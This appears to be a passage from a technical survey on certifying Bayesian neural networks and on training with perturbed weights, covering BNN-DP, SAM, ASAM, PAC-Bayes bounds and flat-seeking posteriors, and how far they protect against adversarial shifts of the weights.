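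The 2023 results also look doubtful for Gaussian posteriors. Wicker and colleagues divided the inputs of a collision-avoidance system into 1.8 million regions and reported that 74 per cent were safe with probability above 0.98. They say they used five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations from a sampled weight vector. A network with four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs has 1,255 weights. By the paper's product formula, five such boxes hold less than a millionth of the posterior mass, so those settings cannot give a lower bound of 0.98. The same problem affects the paper's traffic-sign network, which has 471,000 parameters. Batten and colleagues report the coding error only for the 2020 study, so the cause of the discrepancy here is unclear.

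### Guarantees for the averaged decision

$P_{\text{safe}}$ is the share of sampled networks that are safe, whereas a Bayesian classifier averages the networks' probabilities. Suppose 60 per cent of draws give the correct class a probability of 0.55 and the rest give it 0.01. Most draws are right, but the average is 0.33, so a two-class classifier misclassifies the input. Conversely, when the input can vary within a region, every draw might fail somewhere in it while the average stays correct throughout, because different draws fail at different inputs.

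Wicker and colleagues therefore bound the averaged decision separately. For a fixed input and a set of boxes $J_i$ that do not overlap, the averaged probability of class $c$ is at least

$$\sum_i P(J_i)\,\min_{w\in J_i}p(y=c\mid x,w).$$

These boxes need not be safe, since a box with a low minimum contributes little to the lower bound. The mass outside the boxes counts as zero in the lower bound and as one in the corresponding upper bound, so both bounds are useful only if the boxes cover much of the posterior.

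Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, avoid boxes in weight space. They exploit the fact that most variational posteriors treat the weights of different layers as independent, so one can average over one layer at a time, starting from the last:

$$V_K(z)=\mathbb{E}_{W_K}\big[\mathrm{softmax}(W_Kz)\big],\qquad V_{k-1}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{W_{k-1}}\big[V_k(\phi(W_{k-1}z))\big].$$

Here $z$ is the input to a layer (with a constant 1 appended for the biases), $W_k$ holds the layer's random weights and $\phi$ is the activation function. The last step gives $V_0(x)$, the averaged prediction. Nobody can calculate these functions exactly, so the algorithm bounds each one above and below with piecewise linear functions.

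On MNIST, this method certified input changes of 0.015 on average for a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, and 0.0032 with three such layers. An earlier method by Berrada and colleagues certified 0.009 and 0.0014, even though it considered only weights within 5 standard deviations of their means. The product formula shows that ignoring the tails can exclude most of the posterior. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, Adams and colleagues calculate that cutting each weight off at 3 standard deviations leaves only 0.1 per cent of it.

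The certificate averages over the weights instead of assuming their worst combination, which makes its bounds tighter but means it does not identify any region of safe weights. If an attacker shifts the stored means, the posterior changes and the certificate no longer applies. One could try to bound the average across a set of possible means, but Adams and colleagues do not attempt this.

### Training with perturbed weights

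Some training methods try to make networks tolerate weight changes from the start. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, added a weight attack to training on attacked images. With $n$ training examples, their objective is

$$\min_w\ \max_{v\in V}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert\le\epsilon}L(x_i',\,w+v).$$

The set $V$ limits the change to each layer to a small fraction of the norm of that layer's weights. At each step, the algorithm first attacks the images and then perturbs the weights to raise the loss on them. It calculates the training gradient at the perturbed weights, uses it to update the network, and removes the perturbation. The method was meant to reduce the gap between robustness on training images and on new ones in ordinary, non-Bayesian networks.

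Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, leaves the images alone. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2021), with the objective

$$\min_w\ \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho}L_{\text{train}}(w+\varepsilon),\qquad \hat\varepsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{train}}(w)}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{train}}(w)\rVert}.$$

The first-order solution $\hat\varepsilon$ replaces the exact maximum. Each update therefore needs two gradients, one to find the perturbation and one at the perturbed weights. A single gradient step may not find the worst weights in the ball, so low loss after this step does not certify low loss throughout the ball.

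More recently, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) used weight perturbation to counter catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on quick one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones. Lin attributes this to shortcuts that make the network only appear robust, and disrupts them by adapting the weight perturbation during training. Lin again tests ordinary networks, measuring their accuracy on clean images and under PGD attacks on the images.

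### From a Bayesian average to a worst case

Variational inference with a Gaussian $N(m,\sigma^2I)$ minimises the average of the total training loss $\ell(w)$ over that Gaussian, plus a divergence from the prior. In *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes* (2023), Möllenhoff and Khan connect this average to SAM's maximum. A short inequality shows the idea. For any weights $w$,

$$\ell(w)\le\max_\varepsilon\Big[\ell(m+\varepsilon)-\frac{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big]+\frac{\lVert w-m\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

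because $\varepsilon=w-m$ is one of the candidates in the maximum. Averaging both sides over the Gaussian turns the last term into $k/2$, where $k$ is the number of weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim N(m,\sigma^2I)}[\ell(w)]\le\max_\varepsilon\Big[\ell(m+\varepsilon)-\frac{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big]+\frac k2.$$

Minimising the right-hand side is a form of SAM that penalises the length of the perturbation instead of strictly limiting it. Möllenhoff and Khan derive this objective in a more general way. They treat the average of the negative loss as a function of the Gaussian's moments and replace it with its Fenchel biconjugate, the highest convex function that never exceeds it. Under suitable conditions, some variance gives the same solutions as SAM with a given $\rho$. They also derive a version of SAM that learns a variance for each weight.

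The inequality shows that a low worst-case loss implies a low average loss, but the converse does not hold. Ordinary variational training controls only the average loss, so it does not protect against an adversarially chosen weight change. The constant $k/2$ does not affect training, but with 10,000 weights it is 5,000 nats, so the two sides of the inequality can be far apart.

*Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues, 2023) builds the worst case into the posterior itself:

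$$p_{\text{flat}}(w\mid D)\propto p(w)\exp\Big(-\lambda\max_{\lVert w'-w\rVert\le\rho}L_{\text{train}}(w')\Big).$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how strongly the data influence the density. A weight vector gets high density only if all its neighbours fit the data well. Nguyen and colleagues combined this idea with several existing approximation methods and reported better accuracy and calibration.

### The PAC-Bayes argument

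The usual theoretical case for flatness is a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the expected loss on new data for a whole distribution of networks. Let $P$ be a distribution over weights fixed before seeing the $n$ training examples, and let $L$ be a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, every distribution $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[L_{\text{new}}(w)]\le\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[L_{\text{train}}(w)]+\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

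Foret and colleagues set $Q=N(w,\sigma^2I)$, which adds Gaussian noise to the trained weights. Almost all such noise has length below $\rho=\sigma(\sqrt k+\sqrt{\ln n})$, so they can replace the training loss averaged over this noise with its maximum over a ball of that radius. They also assume that adding noise does not lower the expected loss on new data.

Replacing the average loss under noise with the maximum loss within a radius weakens the bound, and the gap can be very large. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights and 60,000 training examples, and its training loss has curvature 1 in ten directions and 0.0001 in the rest. Noise with $\sigma=0.01$ raises the loss by an average of 0.00055. The worst perturbation within the corresponding radius of 1.03 raises it by 0.53, almost a thousand times as much. The theorem supports training for low average loss under noise, but it does not explain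 why minimising the maximum would work better. Andriushchenko and Flammarion made a similar criticism in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022).

The bound also tends to be vacuous for networks of realistic size. With 10 million weights, 50,000 examples and $\rho=0.05$, a typical setting for SAM, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.000016. Even if the weight vector has length 1 and the prior's variance is ideal, the bound's square-root term is about 17, while the loss cannot exceed 1. A tight bound would still limit only the average loss over new inputs, not the damage an attacker can do to a single prediction.

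### Flatness and the scale of the weights

SAM measures perturbations by Euclidean length, so it inherits the rescaling problem that Dinh and colleagues identified. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) proposed a remedy in *ASAM*, which makes the allowed change to each weight proportional to the weight's size:

$$\max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho}L_{\text{train}}(w+\varepsilon),\qquad T_w=\mathrm{diag}(|w_1|,\dots,|w_k|).$$

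Changing each weight by up to 10 per cent multiplies the output by between 0.81 and 1.21 for both of the equivalent settings in the first section, $(1,1)$ and $(0.01,\,100)$. The layer-by-layer limit that Wu and colleagues use also still works when whole layers are rescaled, but not when individual units are.

Relative size still differs from distance under the posterior because it ignores how firmly the data determine a weight. ASAM allows almost no change to a weight near zero, but the dead-pixel attack in the previous section shifts such weights.

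Flatness has not proved a reliable sign of a good network even when the measure corrects for scale. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested sharpness measures that correct for scale on ordinary networks, including large pretrained ones, in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. The measures did not correlate well with generalisation, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training set.

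### Flat training loss and a chosen input

Training for flatness searches for weight changes that raise the training loss, so it can miss a stealthy attack that alters one prediction and leaves that loss unchanged. In the two-weight neuron from the first section, the training loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so its gradient always points along $(1,1)$ or in the opposite direction. SAM perturbs the weights along this gradient, so it never tests the stealthy shift $(-1.1,\,+1.1)$ for any $\rho$.

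Under the flat-seeking posterior, the difference between the weights still has exactly its prior distribution, because the worst training loss within a ball also depends only on their sum. In a larger network, training for flatness may protect predictions on inputs that resemble the training data, because weight changes that damage those predictions tend to raise the training loss too. To protect predictions on other inputs, training would have to include attacks like the adversarial model search, run separately for each input.

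Experiments have done little to settle how much protection flatness gives. Wu and colleagues and Lin judge their methods mainly by attacks on images, and Foret and colleagues by test accuracy, including after training on wrong labels. The two Bayesian studies mainly measure accuracy and uncertainty. Stutz, Hein and Schiele address the question more directly in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021). They searched for the weight changes that most increased the loss on attacked images, limiting the changes relative to the size of each layer, and found that robustness generalised better in flatter networks. But they studied ordinary networks and measured the loss over many images, so their result does not show how small a shift in a posterior's means would reverse one averaged prediction.
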